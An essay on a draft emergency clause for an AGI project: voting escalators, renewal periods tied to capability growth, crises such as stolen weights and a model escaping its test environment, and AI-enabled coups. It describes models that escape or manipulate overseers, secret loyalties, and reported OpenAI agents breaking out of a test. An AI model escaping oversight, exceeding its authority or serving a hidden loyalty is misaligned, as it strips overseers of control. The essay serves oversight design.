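1. The board may declare an emergency only after thieves have copied the project's model weights, an attack has disabled much of its computing power, or a rival has released a model that an outside evaluator finds as capable as the project's best. A forecast of one of these events is not enough.
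2. The chief executive may ask for a declaration, but only the board can make one. It needs five votes and lasts 30 days.
3. A declaration may let the chief executive start training runs without the board's approval, postpone safety tests on models that stay inside the project, and take computing power from other work. It must name each power. A decision with any of these effects counts as emergency authority, whatever the project calls it.
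4. Releasing a model that has missed a required test, sharing model weights outside the project and giving a model control over its own monitoring each need eight votes, even in an emergency. No declaration authorises an attack on a rival.
5. The first renewal needs six votes, the second seven, and every later one eight. Each renewal lasts 30 days. The board votes on it separately, in the last week before expiry, and an absent director counts as a refusal.
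6. Five days before each vote, every director receives the full test results, a record of each use of the powers, and the latest estimates of rivals' progress, including any that disagree. Directors may question staff in private.
7. When the powers lapse, the project's software withdraws the special permissions. Staff save and pause any training run that the board has not approved, and nobody uses a model that has missed a test until it passes.
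8. A new declaration over the same event, or over its consequences, needs eight votes. The internal auditor decides whether the event is the same.
9. From the declaration until 90 days after the lapse, nobody may add or remove directors, replace the auditor or the outside evaluators, or amend the charter. Each director names a substitute in advance, in case of death or illness. For a year after the lapse, permanently weakening a check that the emergency suspended needs eight votes. Amending this clause always needs eight.
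10. Any member of staff may stop a training run or take a model out of use. A stop that lasts more than a day has no expiry date, and ends only when seven directors accept a written case that resuming is safe.

Ackerman would let a president act alone for a week or two, so that the legislature has time to assemble. The draft gives the chief executive no such period, because nine directors can meet by telephone the same evening and nothing in the third provision is too urgent to wait until then.

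Ackerman concedes that once officials have emergency powers, they may use them in middling crises that the ordinary rules could handle. The clause's narrow trigger is meant to prevent this, as is the rule that directors give up some of their authority each time they declare an emergency. Leaving the clause out would not remove the pressure to skip tests, and the project would then have no agreed way to resume them.

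### How many directors an escalator needs

Ackerman's percentages suit a legislature with hundreds of members. On a small board, they must be rounded up to whole votes, so some consecutive thresholds require the same number of votes.

| Directors | Simple majority | 60 per cent | 70 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
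| 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

A board needs at least nine members for each threshold to require a different number of votes. On a board of five, like those of the nuclear agencies, the requirement rises only once, from three votes to four. If the president's party held three of the five seats, it could win the first two votes alone and would need only one member from outside the party to win later ones.

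Unequal votes cause a similar problem. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes a tentative case for an international project. Such a project might give more votes to the countries that contribute most. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes in the satellite consortium under its first agreements. A country with that share could meet both a simple majority and a 60 per cent threshold alone.

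To estimate how much the rising thresholds matter, suppose each director on a board of nine independently favours the emergency with probability 0.8 at every vote. The declaration passes with a probability of about 0.98, and the three renewals pass with probabilities of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.44. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.29 that the emergency survives all four votes, compared with 0.92 if each vote needed only a simple majority.

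| Chance that each director favours the emergency | Passes four simple majorities | Passes votes at 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Over 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | Under 0.01 |

So an escalating supermajority has little effect on emergency authority that almost every director supports, but makes it unlikely to last when support is only moderate, which is roughly what Ackerman wanted.

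Real directors are not independent, though. If they never changed their minds, an emergency with eight supporters on the first day would pass every vote, and the probability of that is 0.44. Under a simple majority rule, the probability that the emergency would continue is 0.98. If the directors instead always voted as a block because they all relied on the same briefing from the chief executive, eight votes would be as easy to get as five, and the escalator would make no difference. This is a practical reason to give directors their own access to staff and test results.

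A chief executive who appoints loyal directors gets much the same benefit. Suppose loyal directors always vote yes, and each of the others still favours the emergency with probability 0.8. With two loyal directors, the chance of passing all four votes rises from 0.29 to 0.47. With four, it is 0.69, although four is less than a majority of the board. With six it is 0.89, and with eight all four votes are certain to pass.

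The ninth provision stops a chief executive from packing the board during an emergency, but it doesn't help if he packed the board the year before. Somebody else has to appoint the directors in ordinary times. This is awkward in a government project, because the president may both nominate the directors and want the emergency powers. Senate confirmation and a limit on how many seats one party can hold would help, though less if the president's party controlled the Senate.

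### Setting the clock

Political emergencies come up for renewal every month or every few months. An AGI project could change a great deal in that time.

One rough measure of the change is a model's time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. Researchers estimate this by timing human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then comparing the model's success on tasks of different lengths (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

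At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months, or about 1.5 in two months and 3.2 in six. On Ackerman's timetable, the 80 per cent threshold would first apply in month six, when the best models might handle tasks about three times as long as they could when the emergency began. Under the draft clause, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in each period and 1.8 before a renewal first needed eight votes.

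The right period between votes depends on the pace of growth, which has changed. In January, METR (2026) gave the long-run trend as one doubling every six or seven months. A drafter who used the seven-month figure and allowed four months between votes would have accepted growth of about 1.5 times in that period. To accept the same growth at the newer rate, the drafter would have to cut the period to two months.

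The 30-day period may need to shrink again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, 30 days would bring as much progress as 60 days did before.

These conversions don't directly measure danger. A time horizon 1.5 times as long does not make a model 1.5 times as dangerous or let it do 1.5 times as much of the project's work. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, partly because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways. Equal multiples of the time horizon may not even be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from three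 minutes to thirty was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours.

The tasks are also neater than most real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that for tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time, the horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's measured horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

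The growth rate on METR's own tasks looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 per cent, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 in two months. But the reanalysis does not address Naam's objection that the tasks are the wrong ones.

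If Naam is right, a 30-day period is shorter than necessary, and the directors will hold some meetings they don't need. If progress is as fast as METR's tasks suggest, a six-month period could let the project train and use a much stronger model between votes. Making the period too long is the worse mistake, so it makes sense to start with a short one and lengthen it if little seems to change between votes.

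The clause could also tie expiry to a milestone. Developers already retest their models after a certain increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI retested after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. Emergency authority could lapse after 30 days or when the project finished a model with twice the effective compute of its best model at the last vote, whichever came first. The auditor would have to check the compute figure, because the chief executive would benefit from understating it.

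The periods can only get so short. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if automated research made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A board can't meet every day and still understand what it is voting on. She would put a hard limit on how much the project's own models may speed up its research, and at some point such a limit is better than another vote.

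### Stolen weights

Suppose thieves copy the weights of the project's best model on 1 March. The next day, seven of the nine directors declare an emergency, which lets the chief executive start the next training run without approval and postpone its tests. The chief executive argues that the project has to build a better model before the thieves catch up.

The declaration comes up for renewal at the end of the month. The thieves still have the weights and always will, so if the theft alone could justify one renewal, it would justify every renewal. The draft needs another sentence requiring the chief executive to show what the project gained by skipping the tests during the past 30 days and what it would gain by skipping them for the next 30.

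Going faster may not be the right response. The thieves got in once, and if security stayed the same, they could steal a stronger model too. The project doesn't need emergency authority to improve security, so a sensible board might withhold the six votes until the project had fixed the vulnerability.

Suppose the board renews the powers once, then lets them lapse at the start of May, when a second renewal gets six votes instead of the required seven. On 10 May the thieves publish the weights, and the chief executive asks for a new emergency. The auditor would probably call this a consequence of the theft, so the request would need eight votes. That seems reasonable, because anyone with enough hardware can now misuse the old model, and skipping tests on a new one would do little to stop them. If the new model could help, for example by finding software flaws that attackers were about to exploit,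 the board could approve that use once the model had passed its tests.

The bigger problem is that the chief executive could do lasting harm in March, soon after the emergency begins. An escalating vote requirement is weakest on the first day, when a declaration needs only five votes. Ackerman designed his for detention, which the police can end by releasing the detainees. The chief executive could release an untested model in an afternoon, and no one could reliably take it back. If the model can help people make weapons, it does not matter much whether the power to release it lapses 30 days later.

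This is why the fourth provision applies the highest threshold from the start instead of raising it over time. If each director votes yes with probability 0.8, as assumed earlier, the chance of approval falls from 0.98 when five votes are required to 0.44 when eight are required.

Training is harder to classify because it may not be fully reversible, even though the project can delete a new model or keep it on computers with no outside connection. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape, or manipulate the people overseeing it, before its training is complete. And even if the project deletes the model, its researchers still know how to make another. The draft lets five directors waive approval of a training run for 30 days, which is probably too lenient for a run much larger than any before it. A stricter drafter would move those runs to the list that needs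 eight votes.

### A rival draws level

In the second crisis, a competitor releases a model that seems as good as the project's best. The chief executive wants to postpone safety tests to regain the lead.

The outside evaluator first has to decide whether the rival has drawn level, and current measurements are too crude to settle a close case. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but METR still sees little point in caring whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead. The evaluator would have to use several kinds of test and give a range, and the directors would have to accept an approximate judgement of "level".

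The draft also excludes models that a rival has built but not released. This keeps the board from acting on rumours, but it could make the project react months late. As a compromise, the clause could allow a declaration based on secret intelligence if seven directors voted for it, so that weaker evidence would need wider agreement. The estimate should come from people who do not build the project's models, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends.

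A larger fault appears a few weeks later, when the first emergency has lapsed and the same rival releases another model. The auditor could fairly call this a new event. Five directors could then declare a new emergency, and five votes would be enough again after the next release. In a close race, the project could stay in a state of emergency for years without a renewal.

The eighth provision therefore has to treat the whole race as one event, whichever rival is ahead and whichever model it has just released. Ackerman noticed a similar problem with the "war on terrorism". A war between states ends with a visible surrender, armistice or treaty, but nobody could say when a war against terrorists was over. A race to AGI might end with a treaty, but otherwise it has no obvious end, since a project that gets ahead will want to stay ahead. With the amendment, the leaders could cite the race to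 skip tests for 90 days, and after that they would need eight votes each month to continue.

At that stage any two directors can end the emergency, and they may not have good motives. One might own shares in the rival, or want a friend promoted in return for a vote. The charter could require directors to declare their interests and explain any vote against renewal to the others in writing, with a second vote two days later. It could also cap the threshold at seven votes. On the earlier assumptions, the cap would raise the chance of passing the last vote from 0.44 to 0.74. On a board of nine, Kenya's three-quarters rule would also require seven votes, and South Africa's 60 per cent rule would require six.

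Before weakening the rule, a drafter should consider how much harm a mistaken refusal would do. Once the safety tests resume, a new model has to wait for them. If the tests take three weeks, the time horizon of the best models will grow by about 14 per cent in the meantime at the current rate, a smaller difference than METR can reliably measure between two models. Repeated delays could add up if each training run had to wait for the last model's tests. A few weeks might also matter enormously if a rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the chief executive will say that one is. Still, the delay two stubborn directors would ordinarily cause seems a modest harm compared with releasing a dangerous model.

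Secrecy will be a problem at every one of these votes, because the chief executive may say that the evidence about the rival is too sensitive to show the board. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company may withhold from the public to protect such information. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

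That arrangement is workable for the public, which mainly needs to know that somebody independent has seen the evidence, but the directors have to see it themselves. In a government project, an official who controls security clearances could quietly exclude a sceptical director. The project should therefore clear all nine directors and their substitutes before any emergency begins, and the chief executive should have no power to withdraw a clearance during one.

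Because all nine directors are well informed, any of them could leak information. If investigators have real grounds to suspect one of them, that director's substitute could take over for the vote. The auditor should make that decision, because a chief executive could use a claim of suspicion to replace a director who was about to vote no.

### A model out of control

For the third crisis, suppose an engineer sees signs at two in the morning that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. There is no time for a board meeting. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the engineer calls a single point of contact, who stops the run. More senior staff take turns as the contact, and they don't interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

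The engineer then has to justify the stop. A report might go to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams find it credible, it might go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project could learn from CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

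Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal has precedents in factories such as Toyota's, where workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. One objection is that a spy could use the same power for sabotage. She considers letting staff only request a pause, but a request could come too late if a model were improving itself within hours or minutes. She thinks requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would reduce the risk of sabotage. Under the draft clause, managers could end a mistaken stop during the first day, and after that only the board could.

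The pause itself should have no expiry date, and an escalator would suit it badly. Suppose each director independently favours keeping the model switched off with probability 0.8. If the pause had to pass votes at five, six, seven and eight, it would survive all four with probability 0.29, so the project would probably restart the model within 90 days although most of the board wanted it off. Under the draft, seven directors must agree to restart it. If each favours that with probability 0.2, the chance of seven votes is about 1 in 3,000.

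| | Power to go faster | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Five directors | Any member of staff |
| If nobody acts | The tests return after 30 days | The work stays stopped |
| Who has to gather votes | Those who want to keep skipping tests | Those who want to resume |
| Votes needed | Six, then seven, then eight | Seven |
| Main risk of the rule | Two directors slow the project in a real crisis | Three directors keep it stopped for too long |

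The risk in the last row is real. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Three directors who insisted on a complete case could keep the project closed for years while a less careful rival kept working.

A fixed end date would be a poor solution, because the model would be no safer when that date arrived. The charter could instead require the board to hear a safety case within two weeks of the technical staff submitting it. Any director who voted against it would have to name the missing evidence, so that the staff would know what to work on. The project could also ask to resume part of the work, such as studying the model on an isolated computer, while the training run remained stopped.

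Part of the answer is to get the project's rivals to stop as well, so that three cautious directors do less harm to its position. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if an American project pauses over a catastrophic risk, it should tell China so, share evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty.

The seven votes will mean little if the directors rely on the wrong advice. By the time they vote, AI may write most of the project's reports, and the model under suspicion could have written the case for its own release. The point of contact has to stay away from the model, and the same rule should cover whoever briefs the board.

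An escape might also lead to a request to go faster. If copies of the model were spreading across the internet, the chief executive might want to send a newer and stronger model after them before its tests were finished. The draft does not list an escape among the events that allow an emergency, and using the new model outside the project would count as releasing it, so the chief executive would need eight votes. Getting those votes could waste valuable hours if the new model was safe, but if it was unsafe, releasing it would give the project a second model to catch.

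## Whether expiry still binds a project with a decisive advantage

Suppose a project adopts the draft clause, a renewal fails by one vote, and the chief executive ignores the result. Training runs continue without approval, and nobody restarts the safety tests. The directors dismiss her, but she stays. Today she would probably not stay in control for long, because the project needs staff, electricity, chips and a bank account, and a court would soon order the people who provide them to stop. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might not need those people.

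### Leaders who need nobody's help

Before a project builds its first AGI, it has to decide whose instructions the system will ultimately follow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the project's governing board as the most obvious choice, but warns that a private company's AGI might answer to the chief executive alone. If superintelligence followed quickly, whoever controlled the first system could control all the later ones. Even after the emergency authority expired, giving up power would be that person's choice, as it was for Sulla when he resigned his dictatorship. They might do so, for instance by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force them to.

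Outsiders might keep some leverage for a while. Forethought points out that other countries could threaten to go to war, or to withhold components needed to make chips, unless the project shared its model. Forethought favours a consortium of governments partly because its members could oppose one another, but a consortium that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to threaten.

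*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why a leader might stop needing people. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the leader, nobody would be able to refuse.

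Davidson and his co-authors also warn that a leader could secretly train AI systems to serve him while they appeared to serve the institution, or could keep the most capable systems for himself. Either would make a board's job harder, because directors with weaker AI might be unable to tell whom the project's models really obeyed. All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, though he called the number "very made up".

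Automation makes it harder for engineers to stop a project by refusing orders. If a project has 100 engineers and cannot run without 60 of them, 41 refusals will stop it. If automation means the project needs only five engineers, stopping it takes 96 refusals. Suppose each engineer would independently refuse an expired order with probability 0.8. Then at least 41 refusals are almost certain, but the chance of 96 or more is about four in a million. The formula is the same as for a board's blocking minority, except that automation raises the number of engineers who must refuse, whereas an escalator lowers the number of directors who must vote no.

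Automation also gives leaders less reason to accept limits in the first place. Myerson (2008) uses game theory to model leaders who need supporters to win power and are tempted to cheat them afterwards. Potential supporters know this, so a leader can recruit more of them by letting them form a court that could bring him down. A chief executive who has to recruit talented engineers might accept a strong board for similar reasons. If AI does the engineers' work, she no longer needs to reassure them.

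An emergency could speed up this change. Davidson and his co-authors expect less scrutiny during crises, when heads of state might rush AI into use under emergency powers. Under the draft clause, a project could spend the first 30 days training models that automate more of its research. By the time the powers expired, the project might need its staff much less than it did when the emergency began.

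### How a date helps people refuse

People who disagree with a leader may still obey if they expect everyone else to. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights against a government as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can violate some people's rights and stay in power if the others do not join them in resisting. Citizens have different interests, so they may disagree about which violations to resist. Limits on a government last when officials see respecting them as in their own interest, because they expect enough people to react if they don't.

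A fixed expiry date makes a violation easier to recognise. Engineers could argue for months about whether a race is still an emergency, but they can all see that the powers expired on Friday and that the renewal got six votes instead of the required seven. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) similarly argues that the clarity of presidential term limits very likely makes them easier to enforce.

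An engineer deciding whether to refuse has to estimate the chance *p* that enough colleagues will join her. If a successful refusal would benefit her by *b* and a failed one would harm her by *c*, she should refuse when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the harm is four times the benefit, she needs to be more than 80 per cent confident. During the emergency she might put the chance at 50 per cent, because many of her colleagues think the chief executive is within her rights. After a public vote fails, she might put it at 90 per cent, even if nobody's opinion of the chief executive has changed.

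The same effect can help someone seizing power. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes research on military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that coups succeed when soldiers believe that everyone else has accepted the new leader, even if most would rather oppose him. A chief executive could try something similar by announcing that the board had renewed her powers, or that the vote was under legal review. So the directors should publish the result themselves, and staff should know in advance where to look for it.

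Outsiders could act on the expiry date too. A cloud provider can't easily judge whether a training run is dangerous, but it can check whether the board has renewed the power to start one without approval. Its contract could let it suspend service if that power has expired. A court or an allied government could rely on the date without settling a technical argument about risk.

This reply is limited because an expiry date only helps refusers coordinate the power they already have. If the project can run without the cloud provider and the engineers, their joint refusal won't stop it.

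### What presidents do when their time is up

Presidents at the end of their last permitted term offer a test of how well a fixed date constrains a powerful leader. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) identified 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's time in office was due to run out between 2000 and August 2018. They used news reports and earlier scholarship to establish what each president had tried. About a third of those who reached the end of their time tried to stay, and 40 of the 60 attempts succeeded.

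| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution. Even those who controlled the courts and the legislature bothered to change the rule or find a way around it, which suggests that an expiry date has some force. However, the study left out Eritrea, whose president has been in office for 33 years, because the country's constitution never took effect.

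When presidents' attempts to evade term limits failed, the main reason was popular resistance. Constitutions are amended in public, so opponents know what to oppose and when. *Holding the Line*, from the National Democratic Institute (a US non-profit), describes how a broad coalition blocked the legislative vote when President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso tried to amend the constitution in 2014.

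Courts did much less. Versteeg and her co-authors found only one court that had stopped an attempt, Colombia's Constitutional Court, while courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. More recently, Senegal's Constitutional Council blocked President Macky Sall from delaying the 2024 election, according to *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a study for the democracy group Freedom House. Civil society groups were also resisting the delay, which fits Weingast's account that a ruler has more to fear when several groups resist at once.

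A two-thirds success rate makes term limits look weaker than they are, because it leaves out presidents who never tried to stay in office. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but said he didn't try because he knew he would fail. Ginsburg and his co-authors examined 352 leaders since 1875 who served at least until their time was up. Of these, 263 did not try to stay longer, and 71 of the 89 who tried succeeded. We can't tell how many of the 263 wanted to stay, but some of them were probably like Rawlings.

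Term limits hold best where other institutions are strong. Grothe and Vaughan count at least 36 countries whose current leaders have changed the rules on their time in office or benefited from such a change. Freedom House rates more than 85 per cent of these countries Not Free and the rest Partly Free. Respect for term limits can also decline. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), African leaders increasingly observed them between 2000 and 2015, but evasion has since become more common.

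For an AGI project, these cases suggest that a chief executive would be more likely to change the expiry rule than to defy it openly. The draft clause makes the charter hard to amend, but adopting a new one might be easier. All five presidents who relied mainly on a new constitution to restart their term count succeeded. In Togo, Faure Gnassingbé's allies replaced the presidential system in 2024, and he moved to a new post with sweeping powers and no term limit. A chief executive could likewise transfer the models and computers to a new company whose charter had no emergency clause. The clause should therefore bind any organisation that receives the project's models, and moving the models during an emergency should require eight votes.

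Installing a controllable successor was the least successful method, failing four times out of six. A human successor may develop ambitions of his own, but an AI system trained to obey the former leader might not, so AI could make this method much more reliable.

We can learn less from the cases about a project that already has a decisive advantage. Presidents probably seek legal cover because they need judges, soldiers and officials to accept them, and a leader whose AI systems did those jobs would have less reason to seek it. Outsiders can also easily see when a president stays in office after his term ends, but they may see nothing when a project keeps using an expired power, and the project's own staff may notice only that a test is still missing.

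### Whether AI systems could refuse

If AI workers replace the people who could refuse, perhaps developers can train the AI workers to refuse too. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors wrote that existing rules for AI behaviour were not designed to prevent coups. They wanted AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get round a project's security. They also wanted AI systems in a company to refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight of them. Obeying an order to keep using a power after the board had declined to renew it would clearly break that last rule.

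Anthropic has since adopted much of this idea. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and that Claude should refuse to be one of them even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process or by getting around legal and constitutional limits, and whether others can still hold that person to account. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive anyone, sabotage work or resist shutdown.

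Withdrawing help in this way works well when an accelerating power expires, because the unapproved work stops. The same rule should not apply to a stopping power, since an AI system that treated an expired shutdown order as void might restart a dangerous model. The ban on resistance also matters because a misaligned system might claim that its overseers had lost their authority, and people would still need to be able to switch it off.

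Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models but not every specialised model. It might therefore not cover a project's most powerful system, which could be an internal one that the project never releases.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. If the chief executive wants a test skipped and the board has just voted to reinstate it, what a model should do depends not only on faithfulness but also on which of them has the authority to decide.

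An AI model may not be able to tell whether the emergency authority has expired. Davidson and his co-authors warn that AI systems usually have less context than people and are easier to fool, for instance with false information about recent events. Someone could tell a model that the renewal had passed, or give it the wrong date. A safer design would require proof that the authority was still in force. Each renewal could produce a digital certificate, signed by the required number of directors with their own keys, that expires automatically. Without a valid certificate, the model would refuse any work that depended on the emergency authority. This would put the burden of proof on the person who wants to use the authority, as a sunset clause does.

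A certificate can't resolve every dispute. Two groups might each claim to be the lawful board, or the directors might disagree about whether a training run counts as new. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that a model could predict how Supreme Court judges acting in good faith would rule. His report also considers a committee to interpret the rules, but warns that its members could seize power if every AI system deferred to it completely. When the dispute is over a power to speed up the project's work and a model can't determine who is right, pausing the disputed work seems safest.

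The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects more broadly that the American Revolution was illegal, and that a world in which every machine enforced existing law might make some good changes impossible. Davidson largely concedes this and adds that a government which automates its army must in effect decide whom the army will obey in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody discusses the question. The objection is weaker for a project's charter, because a model that declined to skip a safety test would not prevent a later board from openly changing the rule.

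There is little evidence that AI models would comply with a sunset clause. No known published test has given a model an expired authorisation and a direct order from the chief executive to continue. Such a test would be fairly cheap to run. Testers could vary who gave the order, forge a renewal, change the date or add an urgent story about a rival, and record how often the model continued.

Two cases at OpenAI suggest that AI systems don't reliably stay within their authority, though neither involved an expired power. The company's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was willing to exceed its instructions, and its agents broke out of an internal test in July. Even good test results wouldn't prove that a model had no hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors cite an experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked several teams to find a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data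 found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

A chief executive could also train a new model that does not refuse. To prevent this, Davidson and his co-authors recommend dividing training among teams, having several people review the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model so auditors can detect tampering. They say these controls must work even against the most senior executives.

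### What must be in place beforehand

Davidson and his co-authors want their safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which would probably be well before anyone had a decisive advantage. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But some, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, need the other side's consent to change. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists, who would not plan to seize power but might if it became easy. A safeguard that a determined leader could eventually defeat may still be enough to stop an opportunist.

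The most urgent parts of an expiry rule are those that decide who can act when the emergency authority ends. Before the project's models can do most of its research, they should require a valid certificate for emergency work, and no single person should be able to train or run a version without that requirement. By then, cloud providers and chip suppliers should have the right to withhold service after an expiry, and directors and auditors should have access to models as capable as the chief executive's. Davidson suggests governments use AI from at least two companies, so that one company's system could check another's for secret loyalties or shut it down. A board could use an outside model in the same way.

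The directors can change other parts of the rule later, as long as they still have the power to enforce it. For example, they could extend the 30-day period if it turns out to be too short, or require seven votes instead of eight if that would work better.

The project can easily tell outsiders when an emergency power expires. On the first day, it could publish the end date and the votes needed for renewal, even if it kept the reasons for the emergency secret. The directors would then publish the result of each vote. The project could send these terms and the results to its suppliers, its regulators and all its staff, so that each knew the others had been told.

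It is much harder to know when a project is close to a decisive advantage, since its strongest models may never be released. Davidson and his co-authors propose that projects report the abilities of models they use only internally, and who is using large amounts of computing power and for what. Where publication would be dangerous, the information would go to employees, independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is a precedent for reporting conclusions without the details.

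A useful measure of how much the project still depends on people would be the share of its engineers who would have to refuse to work before a training run stopped. The project could report this figure every three months, and auditors could check it by sending some engineers home for a week. If it rose from 41% to 70%, the board could suspend the emergency clause until the certificates and supplier contracts were working. The measure is crude, because a project might gain a decisive advantage through a few exceptional models while most of its staff were still busy. But outsiders could start using it now, without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. Setting up the safeguards a year too early would slow the project somewhat, but if they came even a month too late, the chief executive might be able to refuse them without anyone's agreement.
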